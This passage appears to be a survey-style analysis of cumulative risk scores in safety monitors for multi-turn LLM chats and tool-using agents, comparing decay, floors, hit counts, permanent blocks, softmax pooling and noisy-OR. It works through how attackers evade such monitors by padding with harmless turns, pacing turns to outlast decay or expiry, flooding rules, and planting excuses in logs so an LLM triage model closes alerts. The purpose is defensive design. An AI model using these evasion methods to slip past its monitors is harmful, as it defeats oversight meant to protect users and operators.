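*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents that use tools. Suspicious messages and tool results add to a stored risk score. As the score rises, the system first adds a warning to the model's prompt, then blocks dangerous tools, and then stops the agent from starting helper agents. The operator sets a time-to-live for risk entries, and a periodic sweep deletes those that have expired. Li wants elevated risk to be temporary, which is a reasonable aim for an agent that may run for weeks.

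With expiry, unlike gradual decay, an entry counts in full until it is removed. Suppose each suspicious turn creates its own entry with a score of 3 and a life of 30 minutes, and the system acts at 6. Two suspicious turns 29 minutes apart trigger it, but even a hundred turns spaced 31 minutes apart don't. Renewing all existing entries at each new suspicious turn doesn't help here, because the previous entry has already expired. Renewal helps only when the alarm takes three or more entries. For example, if the system acted at 9, suspicious turns 16 minutes apart would trigger it on the third turn with renewal. Without renewal they never would, because at most two entries would be active at once.

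Li acknowledges, in a planned case study of gradual escalation, that the remaining weakness depends on the time-to-live and the attacker's pacing, but the evaluation doesn't measure that weakness. On 80 handwritten cases, the full system blocked 95.5% of attacks and wrongly blocked 13.9% of harmless cases. Without the part that checks tool requests against fixed policies, it blocked only 54.5% of attacks. Much of the protection therefore comes from rules that need no memory. Li lists a version without risk accumulation as a comparison to run, but gives no result for it.

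If the score decays gradually by the clock, the earlier formula still applies, with hours in place of turns. An attacker whose suspicious turns each score half the threshold has to wait one half-life between them. With the six-hour half-life that Canale uses for security alerts, the attacker can make just under four suspicious turns a day.

When a score decays with each turn, an attacker has to send extra messages but doesn't have to wait, so a script can finish a padded attack in minutes. Decay by the clock only requires the attacker to wait, which is a serious obstacle for someone in a hurry but a trivial one for a patient attacker who can run several attacks in parallel.

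The choice between decay by time and decay per turn also affects ordinary users. If the score decays with time, someone who works through a long afternoon accumulates false positives faster than they fade, while someone who sends the same messages over a week doesn't. If it decays per turn, both users end up with the same score, but someone who stops after a false alarm still has the same high score when they return the next day.

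A monitor could also keep two scores, one that decays per turn and another that decays with time, and act on the higher of the two. Waiting alone would not lower the per-turn score, and a quick burst of harmless messages would barely lower the timed one. An attacker would therefore need both time and harmless messages, but harmless users would also recover at the slower of the two rates. Neither Li nor *SafeDream* tests such a combination.

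### Credit for harmless behaviour

Some scoring rules let a user work off a bad start by giving harmless turns a negative score, which makes padding stronger.

Suppose the invented detector (λ = 0.8, alarm at 6) gives harmless turns −1 instead of 0 and never lets the total fall below zero. An attack with one suspicious turn in two then triggers the alarm at turn 17 instead of turn 5. With one in three, the limit of the score falls from 6.15 to 3.20, barely more than the score of a single suspicious turn. If harmless turns score −2, even an attack with one suspicious turn in two never triggers the alarm.

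Because the score cannot fall below zero, harmless turns can cancel only risk that has already accumulated. Without this floor, an attacker could open with twenty harmless turns and build up a large negative score to offset risky turns later.

Log-odds are a less obvious source of credit. Imagine a monitor like *SafeDream* in which harmless conversations have log-odds of −2.2 on average, a probability of 0.1. Measured against that average, a turn at 0.5 adds 2.2 to the score and a very bland turn at 0.01 subtracts 2.4, so the attacker needs only one bland turn to cancel each suspicious one. *SafeDream* limits log-odds only at probabilities of one in a million, which leaves room for far larger subtractions. A designer could easily fix this with a tighter limit on the downward side, such as a small fixed cap on how much any turn can subtract, however harmless it looks.

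Credit for refusals is riskier still. Tan and colleagues subtract 4 from the score when the assistant safely refuses, on the view that the danger has passed. That is fair as a description of what the user received, but the refusal is the assistant's action, and the user's request is still evidence against them. If the request adds less than 4, a failed attempt lowers the score, so a user could bring it down by asking for things the model is sure to refuse.

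### Making the alarm slow to clear

A detector with several levels of response often restores normal service as soon as the score drops back. To counter attackers who adapt to the monitor, Mishra and colleagues recommend hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for leaving a state than for entering it. They propose, but don't test, requiring a sustained period of low risk before the system clears a user and treating repeated scores just below the threshold as a risk in their own right.

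The first one makes recovery slower. Suppose the invented detector again adds 0 for each harmless turn, and also puts extra limits on the conversation whenever the score is 4 or more. With one suspicious turn in four, the score reaches 4.23 at turn 5 and the limits start. One harmless turn brings it down to 3.38 and the limits end. If the system instead waits for five turns in a row below 2 before lifting the limits, the user needs eight harmless turns to get back to normal, and so does a harmless user with a few stray hits.

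However, hysteresis has no effect until the score first crosses the threshold. With one suspicious turn in seven, the score never exceeds 3.8, so the limits never start.

Counting near misses catches some of these attacks. Suppose the detector also raises the alarm the third time a suspicious turn takes the score above 4.5. The attack with one suspicious turn in four never reaches 6, but it passes 4.5 at turns 9, 13 and 17, so it sets off the alarm at turn 17. The rule acts as a second, lower threshold that a single cluster of stray hits usually won't trigger. An attacker who pads to one suspicious turn in five stays just under 4.5, because the score then has a limit of 4.46.

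The designer also has to decide how long a near miss counts. If near misses expire, an attacker can pad or wait until they do. Padding can't remove near misses that never expire, but then a harmless user who talks to the system for long enough will also collect three.

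## Triggers that do not decay: hard rules, floors and permanent blocks

Padding and waiting both depend on a score that can fall, so a designer can counter them with evidence that stays. There are four common ways to do this:

- An alarm on one severe turn goes off as soon as any per-turn score reaches a high level, whatever the rest of the conversation looks like.
- A floor keeps the running score from dropping below a level set by the worst evidence so far.
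- A count goes up by one at every hit, meaning a turn that scores at or above a set level, and never comes down.
- A permanent block refuses every later turn once an alarm has gone off.

The table shows the effect of adding each of these triggers to the invented detector, which has a decay factor of 0.8 and an alarm threshold of 6. A severe turn scores at least 5, a hit scores at least 3, and the count raises an alarm at the fifth hit. The decaying sum alone would not raise an alarm for any of the three attacks.

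| Added rule | One turn at 5, then only harmless turns | One turn in four at 3 | One turn in two at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a severe turn | Alarm at turn 1 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Floor at the highest per-turn score | Score stays at 5, no alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Count of hits | No alarm | Alarm at turn 17 | No alarm |
| Permanent block | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

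Only the count catches the padded attack in the middle column. If the attacker pads more heavily, to one suspicious turn in ten, the alarm comes later, at turn 41, but still on the fifth suspicious turn. None of the rules catches the last attack, because turns that score 2 are neither severe nor hits. Against triggers that do not decay, an attacker gains more by making each turn milder than by adding harmless turns.

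### Alarms on a single severe turn

Harmless turns before or after a severe turn do not affect this kind of alarm. But a filter with no memory would catch the same turn, so the alarm adds nothing against an attack that stays below the severe level throughout.

Tan and colleagues' system, HRGuard, combines such an alarm with a decaying sum and a permanent block. The judge model attaches the weighted labels and also gives every turn two graded scores, one for how harmful the help is and one for how far it supports a working plan. Both scores count double. The label for emotional manipulation adds 2, pressure to be exclusive adds 2.5, and moving the victim to a private channel or scheduling follow-up messages adds 3. A false identity and financial grooming each add 5.

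Some patterns set off the alarm regardless of the total. They include a graded score of 3 or more, financial grooming, a false identity, and certain combinations, such as scheduled follow-ups with emotional manipulation. Under the published weights, each of these patterns already adds up to at least 5, the alarm level for a single turn. The hard triggers therefore change the outcome only when credit for protective advice or a refusal lowers the same turn's score below 5.

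The benchmark has 1,000 conversations of five user turns each. In half, the user wants help manipulating someone, and in the other half a potential victim asks for advice. Half of the conversations use direct wording, and the rest paraphrase the same requests indirectly. The table gives the share of attacker conversations in which the model ended up giving harmful help, averaged over eight models.

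| Defence | Harmful help |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| General safety prompt | 52.9% |
| Gate on the user's messages | 13.0% |
| Gate on the model's answers | 10.1% |
| Both gates | 0.0% |

The averages for the single gates hide two near-total failures. The gate on messages let through 72.6% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and the gate on answers let through 79.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, about the same as no gate. Tan and colleagues suspect the particular transcripts or the scoring pipeline, since the gate on answers worked on the same model in both combinations they tried.

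The zero in the last row also depends on which model grades the conversations. GPT-4o-mini both scored the turns for the gate and graded the finished conversations. Across all attackers and victims, it found harmful help in 41.4% of conversations without a defence and in 2.2% with both gates. When Qwen2.5-7B graded the finished conversations instead, the figures were 8.9% and 0.9%. A third grader, Llama-3.2-3B, rated the gated conversations as more harmful than the ungated ones, apparently because it misread refusals. The gates probably reduce harm a great deal, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

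These attacks don't test padding, because each moves from context to request to plan within five turns, and the gate on answers fired at turn 1.8 on average. Tan and colleagues varied the decay factor from 0.70 to 1.00, the single-turn threshold from 4 to 6 and the cumulative threshold from 5 to 7, and found no change in the share of attacks caught. This doesn't show that the system is robust, because the median attack turn scored about 13 to 15. A typical turn was far above every threshold by itself, so it hardly mattered how quickly the scores from earlier turns decayed. For the same reason, the cumulative rule alone fired as often as the full system.

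Padding could keep milder turns from setting off the alarm. At the default settings, two consecutive turns that score 4 each bring the running score to 7.4, above the alarm threshold of 6. With six neutral turns between each scoring turn and the next, the score never goes above 5.9, however long the conversation lasts. Three harmless turns are enough if each earns the credit of 1 for protective advice. A five-turn benchmark is too short to include this pattern, and Tan and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

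### Floors

The clearest evidence for floors comes from web security. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting logged-in users who try to access records or functions without authorization. The method scores each request on six signals, including whether the user has opened the record before, whether the identity details agree and how sensitive the operation is. Each signal lies between 0 and 1, and the base score is their weighted sum.

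A weighted sum lets quiet signals hide a loud one. With six equal weights, a signal at 1 and five at 0 give a score of only 0.17. Lin and colleagues therefore define certain combinations as high-risk and give each one a minimum score:

total = max(weighted sum, highest floor triggered)

For example, if the floor for an unfamiliar record combined with a sensitive operation is 0.8, a request with both scores at least 0.8, however normal its other signals look. Network evidence alone never leads to a denial, because many innocent people share an address or switch networks on their phones.

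In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 risky requests, the full system caught 99.8% of the risky ones and flagged no normal ones. Without the floors, it caught 58.6%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is large partly because scripts generated the requests for a test application whose interfaces also shaped the rules and weights. Floors also only help with risky combinations that someone has listed in advance.

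These floors prevent dilution across the signals of one request. Padding dilutes across turns, so a chat monitor would have to keep the floor in force for the rest of the conversation, as the peak term in Corll's formula does. It also matters where the floor enters the calculation. With a floor F inside the update rule, the decaying sum becomes

c(t) = max(F, λ × c(t − 1) + r(t))

If an early turn scored 5 and set F to 5, the invented detector goes off at any later turn that scores 2 or more, because 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6, no matter how many harmless turns come in between. Without the floor, five harmless turns would shrink the 5 to 1.6, and a turn at 2 would bring the score to only 3.3. The drawback is that after one mistaken 5, a harmless user will set off the detector with any turn that scores 2 or more for the rest of the conversation.

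Some monitors apply the same idea to only part of the score. *ClawSentry* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, rates how dangerous the tool is, how sensitive its target is and how dangerous the command is, and uses the highest of the three, so two low ratings can't dilute a high one. It then adds a term for risk built up over the session. That term reflects recent high-risk decisions, so padding could still let it fade.

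### Counts and their false alarms

Padding can't lower a count, but an attacker can still stay below the limit. If the fifth hit ends the conversation, an attack that needs only four recognisable steps always succeeds. Longer attacks are stopped only if the scorer recognises enough of the suspicious turns. If an attack has seven suspicious turns and the scorer has an 80% chance of recognising each one, the count reaches five in 85% of attacks. If the chance is 50%, it reaches five in only 23%. Padding doesn't change either percentage.

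Stray hits still add up in long conversations. The table again assumes a 1% chance of a stray hit per harmless turn, but raises the limit from four hits to five.

| Length of conversation | Harmless conversations that reach a fifth hit |
|---|---|
| 100 turns | 0.3% |
| 500 turns | 56% |
| 1,000 turns | 97% |

A limit of five hits is reasonable for a service where conversations rarely pass 100 turns, but it is far too low for an assistant that someone uses for months in one thread. To keep the figure for 500 turns below 1%, the designer has to raise the limit to twelve hits. The decomposition attacks that Pramod and colleagues collected have a median of seven fragments, so most of them could then finish without reaching the limit, even if the scorer recognised every fragment. If the limit instead grew with the conversation, the trigger would again depend on the ratio of hits to turns, which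 an attacker can lower by padding.

In the detector described in *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026), harmless messages bring the alarm closer. The detector is designed to catch customers who try to copy a language model by collecting thousands of its answers. Each query starts with a suspicion score of 0.20, and the alarm goes off above 0.6. A query of at least eight tokens adds 0.15, and so does a word such as "define" or "explain". A further term grows by 0.0014 with every query in the session, up to 0.35, and never falls.

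In a session of 50 queries, the score can't exceed 0.57, so false alarms are impossible. But after about 70 queries, a single long question containing "explain" is enough to trigger one, and after about 180, any query with either feature is enough. Dai and Dong also simulated heavy users, including a student who sends 100 quick definitional questions, and report no false alarms. That result has little margin, because it requires that practically none of the student's last 30 questions was both definitional and at least eight tokens long.

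Dai and Dong also report how many of 500 simulated harmless sessions, each with 50 queries, had a false alarm: 4.2% at a threshold of 0.4, 1.3% at 0.5 and none at 0.6. The zero at 0.6 follows from the arithmetic. The 4.2% is doubtful, because they explain it with a 14% chance of a long query at each of the last 15 steps. If those chances were independent, about 90% of sessions would have at least one false alarm. On the same assumption, 4.2% is the share of all queries that set off the alarm, and it matches the rate they report for single queries, so it may be a per-query rate mistaken for a per-session rate.

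A score can fall even when the record behind it only grows. Mishra and colleagues record the sensitive details that the model reveals about each person or organisation. They argue that if the record only grows and every turn reveals something new, the score can't go down. However, their formula divides by the most that the model could reveal about everyone mentioned. If the model has revealed everything about the only person mentioned so far, the score is 1. Mentioning a second person doubles the amount that could be revealed, so the score drops to about a half. The monitor would avoid this dilution if it scored each person separately and kept the highest score.

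### Permanent blocks

A permanent block is hysteresis with no way back. Ma and colleagues built one into THRD. Besides grading the current turn, their system has a model read the history and judge whether it is unsafe, and another check judges whether the last answer might help someone do harm. The score for the turn is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

where R is the grade of the current turn, from 1 to 5. H combines the judgements of the history and the answer from the turn before, and it is zero if neither raised a warning. If the score has not fallen over three turns in a row, the system adds a penalty. The safety constraints apply above 2 and the permanent refusal above 3.5.

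The factor in front of H, which Ma and colleagues call "linear decay", depends on the current turn's grade, not on how much time has passed. It gives history full weight when the grade is 1, half at 3 and none at 5, so past warnings count for more when the current turn is harmless. A grade of 4 exceeds the threshold of 3.5 without any contribution from history, so a single such turn is enough to end the conversation.

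Padding can also work against other parts of the detector. The warning about the last answer lasts only one turn, so one harmless exchange clears it. A harmless turn can break the run of scores that triggers the penalty. The judgement of the history resists padding best because the model rereads the conversation at every turn.

To find out what each part contributes, Ma and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and ran the X-Teaming attack on Llama-3-8B. With no defence, 86.7% of attacks succeeded.

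| Version of the defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.59% |
| Without the permanent block | 5.15% |
| Without the check on the last answer | 17.07% |
| Without the grade for the current turn | 25.37% |
| Without the judgement of the history | 26.07% |

The block is the least important of these parts, but it prevents more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Ma and colleagues argue that once a conversation has turned malicious, later turns probably continue the attack, and judging them afresh only gives the attacker more chances. X-Teaming revises its plan as it goes, so the result is good evidence that a block stops retries. That result doesn't show how the block performs against padding, which works by preventing the first alarm.

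A permanent block can make ordinary users lose many more replies than the detector's error rate suggests. If the detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 turns and each false alarm withholds only one reply, a user loses half a reply on average in a 500-turn conversation. If the first false alarm triggers a permanent block, 39% of such conversations end early, and the average loss is 107 replies.

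Neither of the two chat systems with a permanent block has been tested for wrongful blocks in long conversations. Ma and colleagues tested for excessive refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The defence raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama-3-8B. But each test is a single question, so it can't show the effect of a permanent block. In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues told the system which users were victims, and it exempted them. When they withheld that information, the gate wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' conversations with one model and 5.2% with another, although each conversation had only five turns. Ordinary chats would probably be blocked less often, because people asking for help with an abusive relationship naturally describe manipulation. A sudden refusal could also do these people real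 harm.

Real attacks are rare, which weakens the case for blocking every user who triggers a single alarm. In a million conversations with 100 attacks, a block that lowers the success rate from 5.15% to 1.59% would stop three or four more attacks. If it also cut off one harmless conversation in 1,000, about a thousand users would lose theirs. That could be justified where a single successful attack might kill people, but hardly for routine policy violations. Ma and colleagues themselves say the block may be too conservative for general-purpose systems and suggest recovery rules that take uncertainty into account.

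### Graded responses, review and appeal

A detector can keep evidence permanently without making the punishment permanent. Lin and colleagues let low-risk requests through, send an alert or put the session under observation at medium risk, and block only at high risk. They also include a list of exempt cases, a way to undo a bad policy, and a log of the evidence behind each decision. In a system where the AI can act, a monitor can withdraw the dangerous tools and leave the conversation open, much as Li does while risk is high. Never restoring those tools gives most of the protection against harmful actions that a permanent block would, while still letting a user who was flagged by mistake continue the conversation.

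In *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for AI agents in finance, risk accumulated from a user's messages can raise the conversation to "uncertain" but never to "unsafe" by itself. Other parts of the system judge the agent's planned actions, and the agent can still refuse, change its plan or go ahead. This limit protects a customer who has asked several odd questions, but it also means that a long series of mildly suspicious messages never leads to a refusal on its own, even without padding.

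Interruptions can also become rarer as a session goes on. *RATION* (2026) blocks an agent's tool call if it breaks an explicit rule. If the call would exceed a softer limit on accumulated activity, the monitor holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half. A limit that starts at 4 rises to 6, 9, 13.5 and so on, so an agent whose total reaches 100 has been interrupted only eight times. This is sensible for long but legitimate work, but an agent that keeps insisting is also interrupted less often, so the hard rules have to cover whatever must never happen.

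*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal, users either escalate or give up. It recommends acknowledging the person's position and offering another way forward. A permanent block with a fixed message repeats the same refusal every time. Tan and colleagues add an offer of help with respectful communication and personal safety, but a user who accepts it can't continue because the system has already stopped the conversation.

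To challenge a decision, a user or reviewer needs to know roughly what caused it. Mishra and colleagues propose a "decision certificate" that lists the most influential signals and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation. The monitor builds the certificate from recorded changes in the signals instead of having a language model write it as free text, so it can't contain a plausible but invented reason.

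Appeals already exist for whole accounts. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Its penalties range from a warning to suspension and termination. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3.3% of the number of appeals. This percentage doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because many people with a mistaken ban may never appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists reasons for a ban that are unrelated to harmful conversations, such as creating an account from an unsupported location.

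Banned users can still log in to export their data, which limits what they lose. The company answers appeals as soon as it can and asks for patience. The wait may be acceptable for a banned account, but it is little help to someone whose conversation is blocked in the middle of a task. A faster remedy would be to let that user continue with a more cautious model while a person reviews the flagged turns.

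## Weighting signals so that harmless content counts for little

Triggers that do not decay protect old evidence by retaining it permanently. Signal weighting still lets the score change, but informative evidence changes it much more than harmless content does.

If one item scores 6 and n others score 0, their mean is 6/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If each score is instead its own weight, the weighted mean is the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores. This equals 36/6 = 6 for any n, because items that score 0 have no weight.

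Real scorers rarely give harmless content exactly 0. If 24 padding items score 0.5 each, the weighted value falls to 42/18, or 2.33, because together they have twice the suspicious item's weight, although each has only a twelfth of it. A steeper weighting, usually softmax, helps. Softmax gives an item with score s a weight proportional to e^(τs), where τ (tau) sets how strongly high scores dominate.

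| Score of each of the 24 padding items | Plain mean | Weighted by own score | Softmax, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 4.31 | 5.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.33 | 5.51 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 5.30 |

With softmax weighting, even items that score zero lower the combined score slightly, because e^0 is 1 and every item keeps some weight. But the padding needed to halve the score grows exponentially with the gap between suspicious and harmless scores. With τ = 1, it takes about 400 zero-scoring items to halve a score of 6 and about 163,000 to halve a score of 12.

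This kind of weighting prevents harmless turns from diluting the score, but it doesn't accumulate evidence across turns. All three rules are still averages, so ten turns rated 4 score no higher than a single turn rated 4.

### Harm-weighted pooling inside a prompt

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested both kinds of average on single prompts. Their detector, a probe on the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B, takes the mean score over all the tokens in the prompt. If the mean is above a threshold, the system pushes the model towards refusing. They appended harmless sentences to harmful prompts.

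| Harmless sentences added | Harmful prompts flagged | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% |
| 6 | 30% | 67% |
| 8 | 6% | 90% |

The threshold was much of the problem. Padding lowered the mean score from 7.86 to −3.8, below the original threshold of 0, but harmless prompts scored far lower, around −23.7. Bosco and Srinivasan moved the threshold to about −18, which flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the same mean then caught every attack with up to 256 added sentences. The mean leveled off near 0 because more padding can only move it toward the padding's average score.

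That plateau is a little suspicious, though, because it implies that the added sentences scored more than 20 points above ordinary harmless prompts. Perhaps they scored higher because they followed a harmful request, which would help the defender. Or they might score near 0 in any context, in which case the recalibrated detector would also flag a harmless message made up of them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Bosco and Srinivasan concede that an attacker could write padding that scores low enough to bring the mean below the new threshold.

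Their second remedy is a harm-weighted pool, which applies softmax weights to the token scores. Its score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, well above the threshold of 6. They describe the pool as unaffected by padding "by construction", which is slightly too strong because softmax always gives padding some weight. But with a gap of dozens of points and τ around 1, no prompt could be long enough for that weight to matter.

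In another test, a search program looked for an ending that would lower the score. The search cut detection by the mean with its original threshold from 100% to zero and raised attack success from 6.7% to 95%. The harm-weighted pool, the highest single token score, and the mean with the recalibrated threshold still caught all of those prompts. A further search aimed at the harm-weighted pool itself also failed.

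The appended text failed because the model processes text from left to right, so nothing added at the end can change the scores of earlier tokens. Text placed before the harmful part can change them, but these tests don't cover that. They also used single prompts, whereas in a conversation much of the padding comes before a suspicious turn. That padding can't affect a scorer that processes each turn alone, but it may affect one that also processes the history. The closest test across turns is in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, where up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one caused no systematic loss of safety. However, that defence uses a learned summary of the history instead of a harm-weighted pool.

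With harm weighting, as with taking the maximum, one stray high-scoring token can dominate the score of a long harmless text. The harmless prompts that Bosco and Srinivasan use are mostly a sentence or two long, so their 1% false positive rate is weak evidence of how the method performs on long documents.

### Later stages that can lower the score

Even when harmless content can't lower a pooled number, it can lower the final risk score if a later step subtracts that number. *More Is Never Less* (2026) studies this in malware detection, where an attacker adds harmless features to a malicious program. The detector turns each feature into a set of numbers, or channels, and combines each channel across all features. If it adds them up, harmless features can lower a channel that points to malware or raise one that points to harmless software. Keeping the maximum in each channel instead means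 that added features can raise a channel but never lower it. But a classifier then turns the channels into a final score, and if it gives any channel a negative weight, raising that channel makes the program look safer.

A chat monitor could have the same flaw if it took the highest risk score in the conversation and subtracted half the highest "reassurance" score. A suspicious turn scored 5 and a reassuring turn scored 4 would give 5 − 2 = 3. Since a maximum never falls, that single padding turn lowers the score for the rest of the conversation, which is worse than an average would allow. The designer can prevent this by disallowing negative weights, but then context that really does explain a worrying request can't lower the score either.

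### Noisy-OR fusion

To make faint evidence add up without letting harmless events cancel it, Canale combines security signals with a rule known as noisy-OR:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Here r is the current risk of a person, device or service and w is the weight of the new signal, both between 0 and 1. If the signals were independent and each w were the probability that its signal came from an attack, r would be the probability that at least one signal did.

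Four signals, each with a weight of 0.3, raise the risk to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so the fourth takes it past Canale's alert level of 0.7. A harmless event has a weight of 0 and leaves the risk unchanged. Padding therefore can't lower the risk, which falls only through decay, with a half-life of six hours. A patient attacker can still stay below the alert level by spacing out the signals. With one signal of 0.5 every six hours, the risk levels off at 0.67.

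Noisy-OR is equivalent to a plain sum in which each signal adds −ln(1 − w), and a risk of 0.7 corresponds to a total of 1.2. It therefore shares the plain sum's weakness, in that small weights on harmless turns add up. If a scorer gives every harmless turn a w of 0.05 instead of 0, and nothing decays, an ordinary conversation passes a risk of 0.7 at turn 24.

Real signals aren't independent either, and one odd event can set off several rules at once. Canale's system guards against this by requiring two distinct signals for an alert, unless a single signal weighs at least 0.5. This requirement helps an attack that keeps setting off the same faint rule, much as the diversity term in Corll's formula does. A stricter version, which required signals from independent detectors and not just different rules, cut false positives from 290 to 78 a day and lowered recall from 62% to 58%.

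### Rarity weighting, and how frequent firing weakens a rule

The weight w falls as a rule fires more often, because a rule that fires constantly is poor evidence. If s is the signal's score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day, Canale uses either a mild discount, w = s/(1 + log(1 + f)), or a strong one, w = s/(1 + f/10). The table shows both weights for s = 0.8, using natural logarithms. It also shows how many such signals would bring the risk to 0.7, ignoring decay and the requirement for two distinct signals.

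| Firings a day | Mild discount: weight | Signals to reach 0.7 | Strong discount: weight | Signals to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.008 | 152 |

The "strong" discount is gentler on rare rules. It becomes harsher only above about 36 firings a day, where it quickly reduces the weight of common signals to almost nothing.

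In Canale's simulated company network, the combining rule mattered a great deal. The last column gives recall when the alert threshold allows at most ten false positives a day.

| How the signals combine | Recall | False positives a day | Recall within ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR, mild discount | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, strong discount | 62% | 30 | 49% |

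Canale presents the last two rows as noisy-OR without and with rarity weighting, but by the paper's own definitions the first of them already includes the logarithmic discount. The tenfold drop in false positives therefore comes from making the discount stronger. Under the mild discount, the weights above mean that a dozen signals from a rule that fires a thousand times a day are enough for an alert, which may explain the drop.

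Rarity-weighted fusion gives less weight to rules that fire often, which also makes those rules less effective against attackers. One of Canale's rules fires when a program appears on the network for the first time. With no other new software, fusion caught 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs. When the simulated staff also installed 300 harmless new programs a day, it caught 5%. At that rate, a separate malware classifier caught 95% on its own, with 1.6 false positives a day. At 3,000 new programs a day, fusion gave less weight to the classifier's signals as well, and the two combined caught 75% of the attacks.

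The effect was as severe on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Rules for detecting unfamiliar behaviour fired 32,000 times a day, so the discount reduced the weight of each signal to almost nothing. Rarity-weighted fusion raised three alerts a day and found none of the 169 intrusions by the laboratory's test attackers.

In those cases, ordinary activity set off the rule so often that its signals carried little weight. An attacker might cause this on purpose by triggering the rule harmlessly many times before the real attack. Unlike padding, this leaves the existing risk unchanged and reduces the weight of later evidence. The difficulty depends on whose firings the monitor counts. If it keeps a separate f for each user, 90 harmless triggers a day cut the weight of that user's next signal to a tenth. If it counts firings across a whole service that already produces 1,000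 a day, the attacker needs about 1,000 more just to halve the weight. The designer could make this harder by counting users instead of firings, or by measuring f on traffic that people have checked and then holding it fixed. Canale also sends rare, severe signals directly to analysts so they are not lost in the fusion.

### Canale's results under evasion

Canale's evasion tests target other parts of the system, so they don't measure how well noisy-OR or rarity weighting resists an attacker who spaces out signals or floods a rule. One test added bytes to 1,000 malicious programs that a classifier had detected. Random bytes hid none of them, and bytes from harmless software hid at most 1%. Adding 10 kilobytes optimised with full knowledge of the classifier hid 16.8%.

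The other tests concern the language model that reads the alerts after fusion and can close those it classifies as harmless. The attacker writes a plausible excuse into a field that ends up in the logs, checks whether the alert was closed, and tries again if it wasn't. A small model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any excuse. Of the rest, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. The larger Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without an excuse and 17% of the others after one attempt. Allowing up to four attempts closed no more. Simple instructions to ignore the alert rarely worked.

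This repeats the negative-weight problem, since a later stage discards evidence that fusion preserved. Canale uses a fixed policy to send any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more to a person without consulting the model. With that policy and the direct route for severe signals, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The adaptive attacker removed none of the seven attacks it targeted in the complete system, though seven is a small sample.

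A bigger weakness, which doesn't require an adaptive attacker, is that weighting can only protect evidence that some rule has produced. On attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, the recall of tuned rarity-weighted fusion fell from 90% to 22%.

### Good words in spam

Email filters faced an attack similar to padding two decades ago. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones, so a spammer can add innocent words until the total drops below the threshold. The added words subtract from the score rather than dilute it, because the filter doesn't average the weights.

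Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which treats words as independent evidence, and the other was maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary text, rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
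| First good words found by testing the filter | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by testing the filter | 29 | 9 |

The first row shows the best result for each filter among four collections of ordinary text. Finding the best words took over 60,000 test messages, while settling for the first good ones took 3,000 to 4,300. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam because spammers already used them, so harmless padding works only if the scorer also rates it as harmless.

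The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter in normal use, but it was easier to beat for an attacker who could test messages against it, because it gave some words very large negative weights. When it was trained to use smaller weights, an attacker needed 60% to 100% more words. This is another reason for a chat monitor to limit how much a harmless turn can lower the risk score.

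*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) splits each email into parts and treats the email as spam if at least one part is spam, an approach called multiple-instance learning. It calculates the probability that the whole email is spam as 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all parts, where p is the probability that a part is spam. This is noisy-OR again, so harmless parts can't offset a spam part.

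The test used 36,674 emails, with up to 500 good words added to half of the spam. Each filter ran at a precision of 90%. The last column gives estimated recall on the altered half, assuming that the filter still caught the untouched half at its original rate.

| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 added words | Estimated recall on altered spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the whole email | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
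| Email split in the middle | 97.2% | 67.3% | 37% |
| Words split into spam-like, neutral and innocent | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89% |

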